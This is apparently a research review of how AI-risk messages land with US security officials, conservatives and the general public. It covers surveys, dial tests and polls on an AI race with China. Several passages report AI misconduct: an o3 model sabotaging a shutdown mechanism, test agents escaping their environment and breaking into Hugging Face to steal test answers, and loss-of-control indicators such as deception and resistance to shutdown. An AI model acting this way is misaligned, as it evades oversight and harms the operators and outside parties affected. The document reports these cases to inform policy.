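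A majority (54%) expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and only 7% expected it to reduce that risk. A person who fears escalation may want talks with Beijing, or may want the United States to be so far ahead that Beijing backs down. An advocate who mentions the danger of war without proposing a remedy leaves listeners to choose between these responses.

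### Institutions as the obstacle

When respondents named the biggest gaps in the country's defenses against AI threats, 59% chose the speed of response, 48% legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38% coordination between government and companies. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote in a comment. Others complained that senior officials lacked technical knowledge and that the government had no independent way to check what AI companies told it. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, singled out this inability to verify companies' claims as one of the survey's key findings.

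Respondents also saw no process for acting on signs that a model was escaping control, and no agreement on which signs would count as serious or who would have to respond. None of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its limits in cyberspace. The largest group (48%) said this would depend entirely on how the system was built and deployed.

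A briefing that proves AI could escape control would mostly repeat what these officials already think. They might get more from a proposal that specifies which office should test a model, what result should stop its deployment and who pays for the staff. Such a proposal needs some explanation of the danger, but most of the work is in settling budgets and legal authority.

Respondents who blamed institutions did not all want the same reform. In answers about the military's own use of AI, roughly a quarter of the comments on obstacles concerned slow, outdated purchasing, and some blamed "a culture that confuses caution with control". These people wanted the military to adopt AI faster, which is also a goal of the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy. A general who agrees that "the bureaucracy is too slow" may mean either that safety tests take too long or that they delay everything else.

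Officials may also hold views that they don't express. IST claims in its press release that respondents' anonymous consensus for mandatory regulation has not led to broad public calls for it. The survey data don't fully support this claim. It apparently draws on the cybersecurity questions, where 93% favored some kind of regulatory standard but only 26% chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. The survey also didn't record what respondents had said in public. If the gap is real, though, these officials already support mandatory regulation and need a setting where speaking up won't damage their careers, such as a hearing where a senator asks them directly.

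### Officers, cadets and trust in military AI

Studies of military personnel have mostly examined when they would trust AI, a narrower question than how dangerous they think it is. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes earlier research on Australian and Korean soldiers as more descriptive than experimental. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College ran an experiment on senior officers, the group from which the military draws its generals and admirals.

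Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges to imagine a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI technology against a powerful enemy. Each officer rated nine versions, which varied randomly in nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how many civilians died and who regulated it. Because the features varied independently, Lushenko could estimate how much each one changed the officers' trust.

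On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. They trusted AI more for gathering intelligence (0.68) than for strikes, and more when humans kept some control. International regulation also raised their trust. Lushenko expected officers to trust AI more if China or Russia used it too, but he doesn't list this among the main influences he found.

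When deciding whether to trust a weapon, these officers seem to have cared more about its reliability and the rules around it than about whether a rival had one, which is mildly encouraging for people who worry about arms races. But an officer could distrust an inaccurate system and still insist on buying it because China has one. Support for international rules may also be partly self-interested, since Lushenko suggests that broad oversight can spread the blame when something goes wrong.

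Younger people in the military also have mixed views. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024) starts from the common assumption among researchers that cadets will trust AI in future wars. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) surveyed 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 young people in nine countries who had attended university. The table shows net agreement, the percentage who agreed with a statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

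| Statement | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI has many beneficial applications | +88 | +73 |
| I worry about the dangers of AI | +36 | +16 |
| AI is sinister | −33 | +7 |
| AI is more accurate than humans | −7 | +27 |

The cadets saw more benefits in AI than the public did, but also worried more. They saw it as a useful machine that could fail badly, not a sinister one. If officers think the same way, they should find a message about unreliable equipment more sensible than one about a malevolent superintelligence.

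Kahn and colleagues also had both groups identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then offered advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. Cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the public. They were nearly twice as likely to change an answer when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% against 4.6%), but this information made almost no difference to the matched public. The result suggests that future officers pay attention to whether an adviser has been tested, which is useful to someone who wants the military to test AI more thoroughly.

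Defense One (2026) wrote that West Point's efforts to teach cadets about AI "seemed to work", but the study can't establish that. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. The public identified only 52%, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The public respondents also answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, and most weren't American. The aircraft task hadn't changed in those years, as Kahn and colleagues argue, but attitudes toward AI may well have.

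### Would officials react as the public does?

Most experiments on AI messages recruit members of the public because officials are hard to reach. Even if IST had randomly given each of its 111 respondents one of two versions of a message, it could reliably have detected only differences of about 27 percentage points or more, and framing effects are rarely that large.

Joshua Kertzer's comparison of political elites and ordinary citizens, described earlier, offers some hope that experiments on the public are a fair substitute for experiments on officials, although few of the messages it covered had clearly moved either group. Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) quotes Kertzer as attributing many of the gaps in attitudes between the two groups to "basic compositional" differences rather than to elites' expertise. According to Guntermann and Lenz, he found that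 elites and the public held similar views on foreign policy once he adjusted for demographics. If this applies to AI, researchers could learn a good deal about officials from members of the public who resemble them in age, sex and education.

In five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, Bram also found that all three groups were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power when they had the chance. But people need no special training to favor their own party, so this is weak evidence about whether officials and the public differ on subjects that officials study for a living.

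AI is becoming such a subject. Nearly all of IST's respondents had worked on AI policy, and many had presumably heard the main arguments before. A message that surprises a voter may be the tenth version an official has heard that year. Officials also have to think about what their department can legally do and how their superiors will react, while a survey participant only has to tick a box. The West Point experiment hints at a difference too, since information about testing influenced cadets but not similar young people. (It did influence the public when Horowitz and Kahn analyzed all 9,000 participants in their original study.)

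Experiments on the public are probably most useful for screening messages. If an argument makes hawkish voters want a faster arms race, advocates should be wary of using it on hawkish officials. But an argument that raises voters' concern by 4 points may not have the same effect on Pentagon officials.

### Loss of control as an intelligence problem

Some analysts now explain AI risk in the vocabulary of national-security officials rather than that of AI safety. The clearest example is *AI Loss of Control Risk*, an earlier IST report by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026). They observe that policymakers often regard loss of control as close to science fiction, and they want to replace that image with evidence. They use "indications and warning", a method American intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to spot an attack before it came.

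The method distinguishes indicators from indications. An indicator is something analysts decide in advance to watch for, such as troops gathering near a border, and an indication is evidence that it is happening, such as a satellite photograph of the troops. The IST report proposes seven indicators for AI, including deception, unauthorized acquisition of resources and resistance to shutdown, and lists indications for each. One indication of resistance to shutdown is an experiment by the research group Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials.

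The report also sets out color-coded warning levels, which it compares to the military's DEFCON system and Britain's terrorism alerts.

| Level | Color | Evidence (simplified) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | No signs of loss of control, even in research |
| 1 | Green | Signs only in research and controlled tests |
| 2 | Yellow | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same behavior |
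| 3 | Orange | Repeated incidents that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Red | Widespread incidents and measurable harm |
| 5 | Black | Controls have failed and harm is occurring on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and her coauthors decline to say which level applies today. By their own definitions, though, the level was at least yellow in February 2026, because they say all seven indicators had already appeared in both research and real use.

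The advantage of this translation over most security frames is that it uses the language of military threats without a foreign enemy, because analysts watch the AI system itself. A listener who accepts it has no obvious reason to want a bigger arsenal. The translation also turns an argument about the distant future into the routine task of collecting and grading reports, which intelligence agencies already know how to do.

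It also has weaknesses. The American military defines an indicator in terms of an adversary's intentions, so an analyst who applies the definition to software may start to see hostile intent in a program that is only badly trained. A warning system can also encourage officials to wait for a warning. IST's respondents split 39% to 39% on whether reliable signs would come before human-level AI. The February report itself acknowledges that by the red level such systems may already be in large-scale use and could act faster than people can respond.

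No published study has yet tested whether this vocabulary persuades officials better than plain language. The report addresses one of the survey's main complaints, that nobody had agreed on what counts as a serious warning. But it leaves detailed responses to later publications, so officials still don't know whom to contact when the level rises from yellow to orange.

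## Tests of AI risk messages on conservatives and the general public

No published experiment appears to have compared security and ethics frames for AI risk, either among officials or among the public. Existing tests make other comparisons, such as between messages about jobs and messages about extinction, and several come from groups that want people to act on AI risk. They still offer some evidence about conservatives. In one set of focus groups, warnings from the heads of AI companies did not convince conservatives, but an account of a real incident alarmed them.

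### Company leaders and the Hugging Face break-in

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial-test focus groups, on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20. The participants were conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see how they react to each part of a script.

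The first script argued that listeners should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build advanced AI, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious doesn't explain the difference. Conservatives may have suspected the executives of promoting their products, or they may distrust the technology industry in general. Musk's support for Donald Trump in 2024 was apparently not enough to win them over.

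The second script replaced the executives with the break-in at Hugging Face. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A Fortune article summarized in MF Strategies' *The Impact* said the models were stealing test answers. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation on August 26. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), it found that the agents were looking for a check on their answers that OpenAI never ran. MINT Research also reports that software that monitors the models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but that OpenAI wasn't running it during the tests.

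Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded speculative in July now seemed real. Engagious reports that the story had a sizable persuasive effect and that the new script worked with men and women of both ideologies.

We can't be sure that people were persuaded by the incident, because the news, the date and other parts of the script also changed between the rounds. The new version added an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. Engagious describes no random assignment, and its summary gives no number of participants, dial scores or sponsor. To isolate the effect of the incident, researchers would have to give the two versions to randomly chosen halves of one sample on the same day.

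The explanation is still plausible, because dismissing an event means disputing the facts, while a listener can dismiss a forecast just by doubting the forecaster. The danger also came from an American company's own software rather than a foreign enemy, which may make the story less likely to encourage an arms race, although Engagious doesn't report asking about that. Advocates who rely on such a story have to keep it accurate as investigators learn more. METR, for example, published its findings six days after the last focus group.

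Participants in the second round compared the incident with *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious suggests that admitting the resemblance to science fiction gave them a familiar reference point. But Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) warn in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that films like these give people the impression that an AI takeover belongs with superhero villains rather than in serious policy debate.

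### Extinction, jobs and weapons

Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, about nine months before the break-in. They work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk, the communications agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They name no funder. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition.

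Messages about jobs did best, messages about children also did well, and messages about extinction did worst. The theme closest to a security frame was weapons of mass destruction. Trippenbach and colleagues describe its appeal as modest, but people rejected the messages on inequality, mental health and extinction more often, so it apparently ranked third of the six themes. It appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

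This is weak evidence that security messages about AI suit conservatives. A weapon made with AI threatens everyone, so a person could choose such a message without thinking about the nation in particular. The researchers also suspect that world events raised the theme's score. The test measured which messages people preferred, not whether reading them changed anyone's views on weapons, testing or China.

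A more general limitation is that the method ranks messages against each other and includes no group that read nothing, so one theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive. With only three messages per theme, one weak message can also lower a theme's average a lot. A message about an AI therapist who made a patient doubt reality did this to the mental-health theme. Without it, the theme's average would have been about zero, meaning that people chose its messages as best and worst about equally often.

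In the paper's detailed results, extinction ranked worst or second-worst among the themes in most demographic groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's summary overstates this result by calling extinction the lowest-performing theme in all demographic groups.

A British trial also found that messages about extinction did poorly. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a randomized study that Social Change Lab, a group that researches social movements, ran in March 2026. The study measured how willing 3,467 adults were to act after reading about various harms from AI. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative, so it probably doesn't mean that everyone was ready to act. Jobs might not have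 come first in Trippenbach and colleagues' study if it had included an environmental theme.

It is unclear who paid for the British trial. In Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab asked donors for $52,750 for a project that included message experiments, and listed the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent funders. That project may not be the same study, since it was to have about 1,600 participants in Britain and the United States. The fund's support for the lab could raise doubts about the success of environmental messages, though the researchers registered their plan for the British trial in advance, which limits their freedom to favor a result.

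Social Change Lab has also studied military AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that the group found autonomous weapons to be the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. The issue people fear most may not be the one they act on. Someone may fear autonomous weapons more than data centers but sign only a petition about data centers, because a data center is planned nearby and the council will vote on it next month. Both fear and action matter to an advocate who wants hawkish voters to accept limits on military AI, and a message that does well at producing one may do badly at producing the other.

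Extinction messages can still have an effect even if they rank last. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi on 10,800 Americans and Britons, in which accounts of existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. A ranking from October 2025 could also be out of date, because opinion may be changing. In *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, a canvasser for candidates who favor AI safety reports that voters became more willing to discuss the subject over about six months, though this is weak evidence because the canvasser wanted to hear it.

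The Hugging Face break-in is another reason to repeat the test. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people struggle to imagine an AI takeover because nothing like it has happened, whereas people in 1983 could picture nuclear war because of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The break-in killed nobody and is very far from extinction, but it is at least a real case of AI systems acting outside their operators' control. A message that started with the break-in might do better than one that started with the end of humanity, even if both asked for the same law.

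### From concern to policy

An experiment published in the journal Science Communication in 2025 tested whether a longer warning changes what people want the government to do. In May 2024, the researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans and randomly assigned them to three groups, all of which read a definition of AI. One group read nothing else, another also read an invented news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits for jobs, health care, public safety and education, and the third also read an invented article on its risks in the same areas.

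The risks article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points on a 7-point scale, and the benefits article raised them by 0.40. But the risks article raised support for federal regulation by only 0.21 points, about a quarter as much as it changed expectations. It also made people more likely to agree that scientists should understand the problems AI might cause before releasing more of it. The benefits article had no clear effect on either question. This resembles the climate experiments, where messages mostly changed the belief they addressed most directly.

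The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. This left 1,330 people in the control group, 829 who read about benefits and 877 who read about risks. If the rule removed impatient people from only two of the three groups, the groups were no longer fully comparable. The article about risks also combined job losses, surveillance and robots without feelings, so the results can't show which danger mattered. The researchers didn't report whether conservatives responded differently.

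FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) is the most informative of these studies on ethical messages. FrameWorks is an American nonprofit that advises advocates on communication, and its report names no funder. The research included 8,255 people, of whom 7,867 took part in three online experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. The researchers randomly assigned each participant in the experiments to read one of several short messages or nothing. They tested 32 messages in all, including ones about rights, fairness, justice and responsibility, but none that presented AI as a threat to the nation.

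Many of the messages said that companies put profit above the public interest and that AI does the most harm to "Black, Brown, and low-income communities". Some changed what people understood. For example, compared with people who read nothing, those who read a message describing AI as echoing the interests of powerful people were 6.5% more likely to agree that biased generative AI causes harm. The experiments also included questions about support for policies, such as letting citizens sue over harmful AI products, but the graphs FrameWorks Institute published leave out the answers. With 32 messages and several outcomes, a few of the apparent successes are probably due to chance.

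About 40% of the participants, more than 3,000 people, were Republicans or leaned Republican. That is far more than in most of the climate experiments, and their responses could show whether appeals to justice put conservatives off, as advocates of moral reframing would expect. But the published results aren't broken down by party.

FrameWorks Institute recommends telling people that AI finds patterns in data and "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". In focus groups and interviews, this message reassured people who had thought that AI might one day take over, and they began to describe it as a technology that humans can control. The researchers count this as a success because it turned attention to bias and other present harms, but the result should worry anyone who wants to warn people about loss of control.

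However, an AI system doesn't need to be conscious to escape human control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so whether or not they were aware of anything. Telling people only that AI lacks awareness can therefore give them a false sense of safety, even if it's true. An advocate could avoid this by adding that software without feelings can still act in ways its makers didn't intend.

FrameWorks Institute also reports that when AI causes harm, people tend to blame the person who used it and overlook the company that built it. They then focus on controlling a few "bad actors" and underestimate the need to regulate the industry. If that is right, a message about terrorists using AI to make a weapon could strengthen this tendency, and its audience might ask for more surveillance of terrorists instead of the tests of AI models that the advocate wanted. Nobody has yet tested this, but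 an experiment on misuse could easily include both remedies.

### What conservatives would accept

The conservatives in the dial tests distrusted bureaucracy and disliked "more regulation" as a general idea. After hearing about present problems and future risks they grudgingly accepted some government regulation, and they were more receptive to specific measures. Engagious tested six:

- The Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks.
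- AI companies must report incidents of concern.
- Companies must have a "kill switch" that turns AI off in a crisis.
- The United States tightens export controls on AI chips.
- States may pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing.
- Citizens get more say over data centers.

In the first round, participants supported these measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This suggests an advocate may not need to convince people of the extinction risk before proposing a test or a reporting rule. The result also fits Eitel's climate experiment, in which Republicans' support depended more on the policy than on the message. A rule for reporting incidents is easier to picture than "regulation", and a listener who distrusts federal agencies can see how little it requires.

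Support for the whole list is harder to interpret because it combines chip controls, which are aimed at rivals, with other measures, most of which restrain American companies. A hawk could favor the list mainly because it would hold China back. Liberals had their own doubts about enforcement. Some thought companies would ignore the rules or the government would enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

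The participants also heard a script from the other side, which promised great advances in health, food production and the economy. They found many of its claims hard to believe. But Engagious's list of the script's arguments doesn't include the claim that safety rules would let China win, which is probably the strongest reply for a hawkish audience. So we don't know how many conservatives would still support the six measures after hearing that claim.

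Conservatives already worried more than liberals that China and other countries would get advanced chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men also worried that if the United States restrained itself, nothing would force China to do the same. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

Jervis's account of the security dilemma helps explain their position, because a binding agreement is meant to stop a rival from exploiting the other side's restraint. Someone can therefore oppose unilateral American limits but favor the same limits in a treaty. An advocate who heard only the objection to unilateral limits would wrongly conclude that these men support an AI race.

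"Most" of "some" of the men in a series of focus groups could be three or four people, and the summary gives no count. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a larger study, offers limited support. It reports an experiment in seven countries in which people evaluated randomly varied proposals for regulating AI. On average they preferred international to national regulation, and the preference was stronger for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing. But these averages are for the whole public and could hide opposition among conservatives.

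Most respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey also favored arms control, though they had more faith in other measures. The men in the focus groups may not have considered how anyone would verify China's compliance. Researchers could test how much verification matters by describing an agreement to conservatives and randomly varying whether it includes inspections. If support depended heavily on inspections, advocates would have to explain how a treaty could be enforced before counting these men as supporters.

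## Public opinion on an AI race with China

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* and the academic paper *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argue that talk of an AI race undermines cooperation between countries. If such talk persuades ordinary Americans, it should make them more supportive of military AI and less willing to work with China. A 2018 experiment tested messages like this, and later polls have asked Americans what they would give up to stay ahead.

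### Three messages about a race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe an experiment on 2,000 American adults, with an analysis plan that they registered in advance. Everyone read that "leading analysts" believed an AI arms race was beginning. The text said that the United States and China were spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. About a quarter of the participants read nothing more. The others also read one of three messages:

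- The stay-ahead message said that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI and to work with American companies, especially on military systems. It quoted a leaked memo by a senior National Security Council official, which compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- The race-risk message warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI that they could not understand or control, and that a crisis could then escalate to nuclear weapons. It quoted Elon Musk, who called competition between nations over AI the "most likely cause of World War Three".
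- The common-humanity message gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking. He said that AI could be "the worst event in the history of our civilization", but that researchers could also create it "for the good of the world".

Participants then rated two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The averages in the table are calculated from the published answers, with "don't know" counted as an average answer, as Zhang and Dafoe did.

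| Message | Invest more in military AI | Cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Stay ahead | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Race risk | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Only the race-risk message had a clear effect, and only on military investment. Zhang and Dafoe report that it lowered agreement by 27%. This is the fall in the average score, from 0.61 by about 0.17 points on a scale four points wide, not the share of readers who changed their minds. A percentage makes little sense here because zero is only the middle of the scale. If the average had started at 0.17, the same shift would have been a fall of 100%.

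People's answers changed modestly. Without a message, 49% agreed with more investment and 14% disagreed. With the race-risk message, 46% agreed and 20% disagreed. The report's opening summary says the information "slightly decreases" support, which is a better description. A rough calculation puts the margin of error at 0.14 points, so the true fall could be as small as 0.03 points or as large as 0.3.

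This result is harder to explain because the common-humanity message contained an identical paragraph about accidents and nuclear escalation, yet barely changed support for investment. If that paragraph had persuaded people, both messages should have worked, so the difference must come from the quotations or from chance. Musk blamed competition itself, which is a reason not to join in, while Hawking blamed poor preparation, which a reader could take as a reason for the United States to invest more. But three messages and two statements make six comparisons, and if these were independent, chance alone would produce at least one apparently clear result about a quarter of the time.

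Hawking's message was the closest of the three to an ethics frame, but it wasn't very close. He mentioned the good of the world only briefly, after a long warning about war, and didn't say that anyone had a duty to others. The message's failure is therefore weak evidence about how a real moral argument would do.

### What everyone had already read

Each message also came from a different speaker. Readers who admired Musk in 2018 may have responded to him rather than to the danger of war, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. His reputation has changed a good deal since then. In 2026, a script that relied on warnings from Musk and two other AI executives did not move the conservatives in Engagious's dial tests, so the experiment's message from Musk might not work on them today.

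A bigger problem for anyone who wants to know whether race talk is harmful is that the control group had also read that an arms race was beginning. The statement about investment repeated the idea, mentioning both the arms race and falling behind China. If this made everyone much keener on military AI, all four averages would have risen together, and comparing them would not reveal the effect.

The experiment therefore measured what each message added for people who had just heard about a race. The stay-ahead message did not increase support for military AI. Average support among people who saw it was slightly lower than in the control group, and a rise of even 0.1 points would be hard to reconcile with the data. Appeals to beat China may not make people want more weapons, or the opening text may have already persuaded everyone such an appeal could persuade.

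A better design would give some people a neutral opening, such as a statement that many countries are developing AI for their armed forces, and would attribute every message to the same speaker.

### Investing and cooperating at once

People who wanted to cooperate with China were only slightly less likely than others to want more military AI. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, where −1 would be a perfect negative relationship and 0 no linear relationship. Zhang and Dafoe conclude that many people don't see the policies as mutually exclusive. This view is coherent, since the United States built nuclear missiles during the Cold War while negotiating limits on them with the Soviet Union.

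A correlation near zero can also hide real disagreement. Hawks who want only investment and doves who want only cooperation push the correlation below zero, but respondents who agree with every statement or always choose the middle answer push it back up. The survey also presented each statement separately, so respondents didn't have to choose between them.

Zhang and Dafoe report that 29% of those who favored cooperation also favored more military investment. That looks too low, because about 48% of the whole sample favored investment, and when two answers are nearly unrelated, we would expect a similar share among supporters of cooperation.

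They also suggest that the race-risk message made people more likely to see a conflict between the policies. Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* gives a correlation of −0.12 for people who read that message and −0.06 for people who read no message, but groups of about 500 can easily differ that much by chance. Still, their advice to explain how the spending contributes to an arms race seems sound, because people who fear a race may otherwise go on supporting that spending.

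### How much Americans want to lead

Polls seem to differ on how much Americans care about leading in AI, mostly because they use different scales. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a survey that spring in which 2,000 people rated the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10. Of these, 37% chose 10 and 72% chose 6 or higher. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 called American leadership extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not at all important.

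Enthusiasm probably didn't collapse in a year. Someone who considers leadership "somewhat important" might well choose 6 or 7 on RAND's scale, and the 77% in Pew's survey who called it at least somewhat important are close to RAND's 72%. A writer could use either poll to describe the public as eager or lukewarm, depending on which answers they count as enthusiasm.

RAND asked whether Americans share the Trump administration's view that AI is a contest the country must win, and concluded with "a resounding yes". The survey questions can't support this conclusion, because people can call leadership important without considering what they would give up for it. Most people would also say their country should lead in medicine, but that doesn't mean they would drop the rules on testing drugs.

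Polls are more informative when they ask people to rate several goals on the same scale. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a September survey of 2,140 adults on what the government should prioritize. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

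Republicans care more about the competition than Democrats do. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. The gap between age groups was larger, with 56% of people over 64 giving that answer and 26% of those under 30. But AP-NORC found that the two parties agreed about human control, and 54% of Republicans thought that AI was developing too quickly. An advocate who speaks to Republicans about keeping control of AI therefore starts from common ground and doesn't need to mention China.

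Many Americans also believe their country is behind in AI. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was more advanced, 12% thought the United States was, and a third were unsure. By Jervis's logic, such beliefs matter even if they are inaccurate. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter from the 2018 study, warned that exaggerating China's abilities could increase tensions.

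### When safety has a price

Other polls asked whether people would accept a cost for safety, and they named different costs:

- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports support for independent safety standards for AI companies, with no cost attached.
- Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, describe a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that works on American competitiveness. It offered a choice between keeping rules for safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules.
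- Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* set "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation" against fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness.
- Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports a later question from the same polling firm, which asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter rules that might hand China the lead.

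| Cost named in the question | Source | For safety | For speed or fewer rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 86% | – |
| Slower AI development | Vigers and Lall, 2025 | 80% | 9% |
| Slower innovation | Change Research, March 2025 | 62% | 20% |
| China may take the lead | Swartz, April 2026 | A majority | – |

The table doesn't show how much people would give up for safety, because the questions differed in too many other ways. Gallup asked about maintaining rules, which suggests that they already exist and that dropping them would be the risky step, while "strict rules" sounds like something new. Gallup also surveyed all adults, while Change Research surveyed only registered voters. To measure the effect of mentioning China, a pollster would have to ask everyone the same question and randomly vary only the last few words.

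Mentioning China may reduce Republican support for AI regulation. In March 2025, a majority in each party preferred stricter rules even if those rules made American companies less competitive globally. For an April 2026 question that mentioned China taking the lead, Swartz says only that more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it, so support may have been below half. Any drop could also reflect a year of partisan argument about AI.

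A pollster's wording can strongly influence the answers. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development, asked voters to choose between "a careful controlled approach" and moving "as fast as possible" to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose the careful approach. Few people will say they oppose being careful. The question also explained that the careful approach would keep dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a hawk could choose it without wanting to slow down.

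America's New Majority Project asked respondents whether rapid AI development in the United States or the Chinese Communist Party leading the world in AI was the greater risk to American safety. A plurality chose Chinese leadership in AI. The project advised readers that the threat from China "can soften support for restrictions", but also reported that only a minority wanted rapid development.

Interest groups have continued to commission polls on this subject. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes one paid for by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations whose members could lose work to AI. More people supported safeguards on AI than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. Like AP-NORC's poll, this one had people rate the two separately, so it doesn't show which one they would give up.

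### Wanting the lead and the rules

In Gallup's 2025 survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% preferred to keep safety rules even if development slowed. The same people answered both questions, so at least 59% must have given both answers. Change Research's polls also found majorities in favor of strict rules, as well as majorities in favor of keeping America's lead and slowing China down.

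The two views seem inconsistent only if every rule brings China closer to winning. Someone who thinks the United States is two years ahead can accept six months of testing and still expect it to be first. Others may think rules protect the lead. For example, most voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll wanted AI companies to improve their security, and many worried that China would steal the companies' best models. A company that spends money on guarding its models has less to spend on building the next one, but better security can keep China from stealing and copying its work.

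People may also disagree about what leading means. A country can lead in passenger aircraft because its planes are safe, and it would soon lose that lead if they crashed. RAND found that people who were more familiar with AI thought American leadership was more important but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND takes this as a sign that many Americans want to lead because they see opportunities in AI. People who see AI this way have less reason to fear rules than people who see it as a weapon.

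Most Americans want the country to develop AI with its allies. When Gallup asked how it should do so, 42% preferred working with a broad group of allies and friendly countries, 19% with only its closest allies, and 14% independently. Even among Republicans, only 19% chose to work independently. Safety rules would disadvantage American companies less if allies adopted them too, although China could still ignore them.

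Polls that forced a choice between leading in AI and having safety rules suggest that most people pick the rules when they compare the two. Respondents who were asked about each goal separately may never have considered that the goals could conflict. For an advocate of testing, Gallup's most useful figure may be that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, compared with 48% who wanted the government to do it.

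### If rivals build the weapons first

Weapons are the exception. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39% of respondents to the same 2025 survey supported the United States developing autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. When respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%.

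This is close to Jervis's description of people who accept restraint until they imagine someone exploiting it. It is also odd, because 85% of the same sample said countries were already competing for the most advanced AI, and 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that a foreign government would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. Many respondents could have assumed from the start that rivals were building these weapons, but some apparently didn't apply that belief to the question until the pollster mentioned it, which is how framing usually works.

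Americans accept some parts of arms-race thinking more readily than others. They widely accept that there is a race. They are divided on how bad losing would be, and only 38% of RAND's respondents expressed the highest level of concern about Chinese leadership in AI. They mostly reject the idea that restraint on AI in general is dangerous, and only 9% in Gallup's survey wanted speed at the expense of safety rules. But a majority accepts that idea for autonomous weapons once a rival has them.

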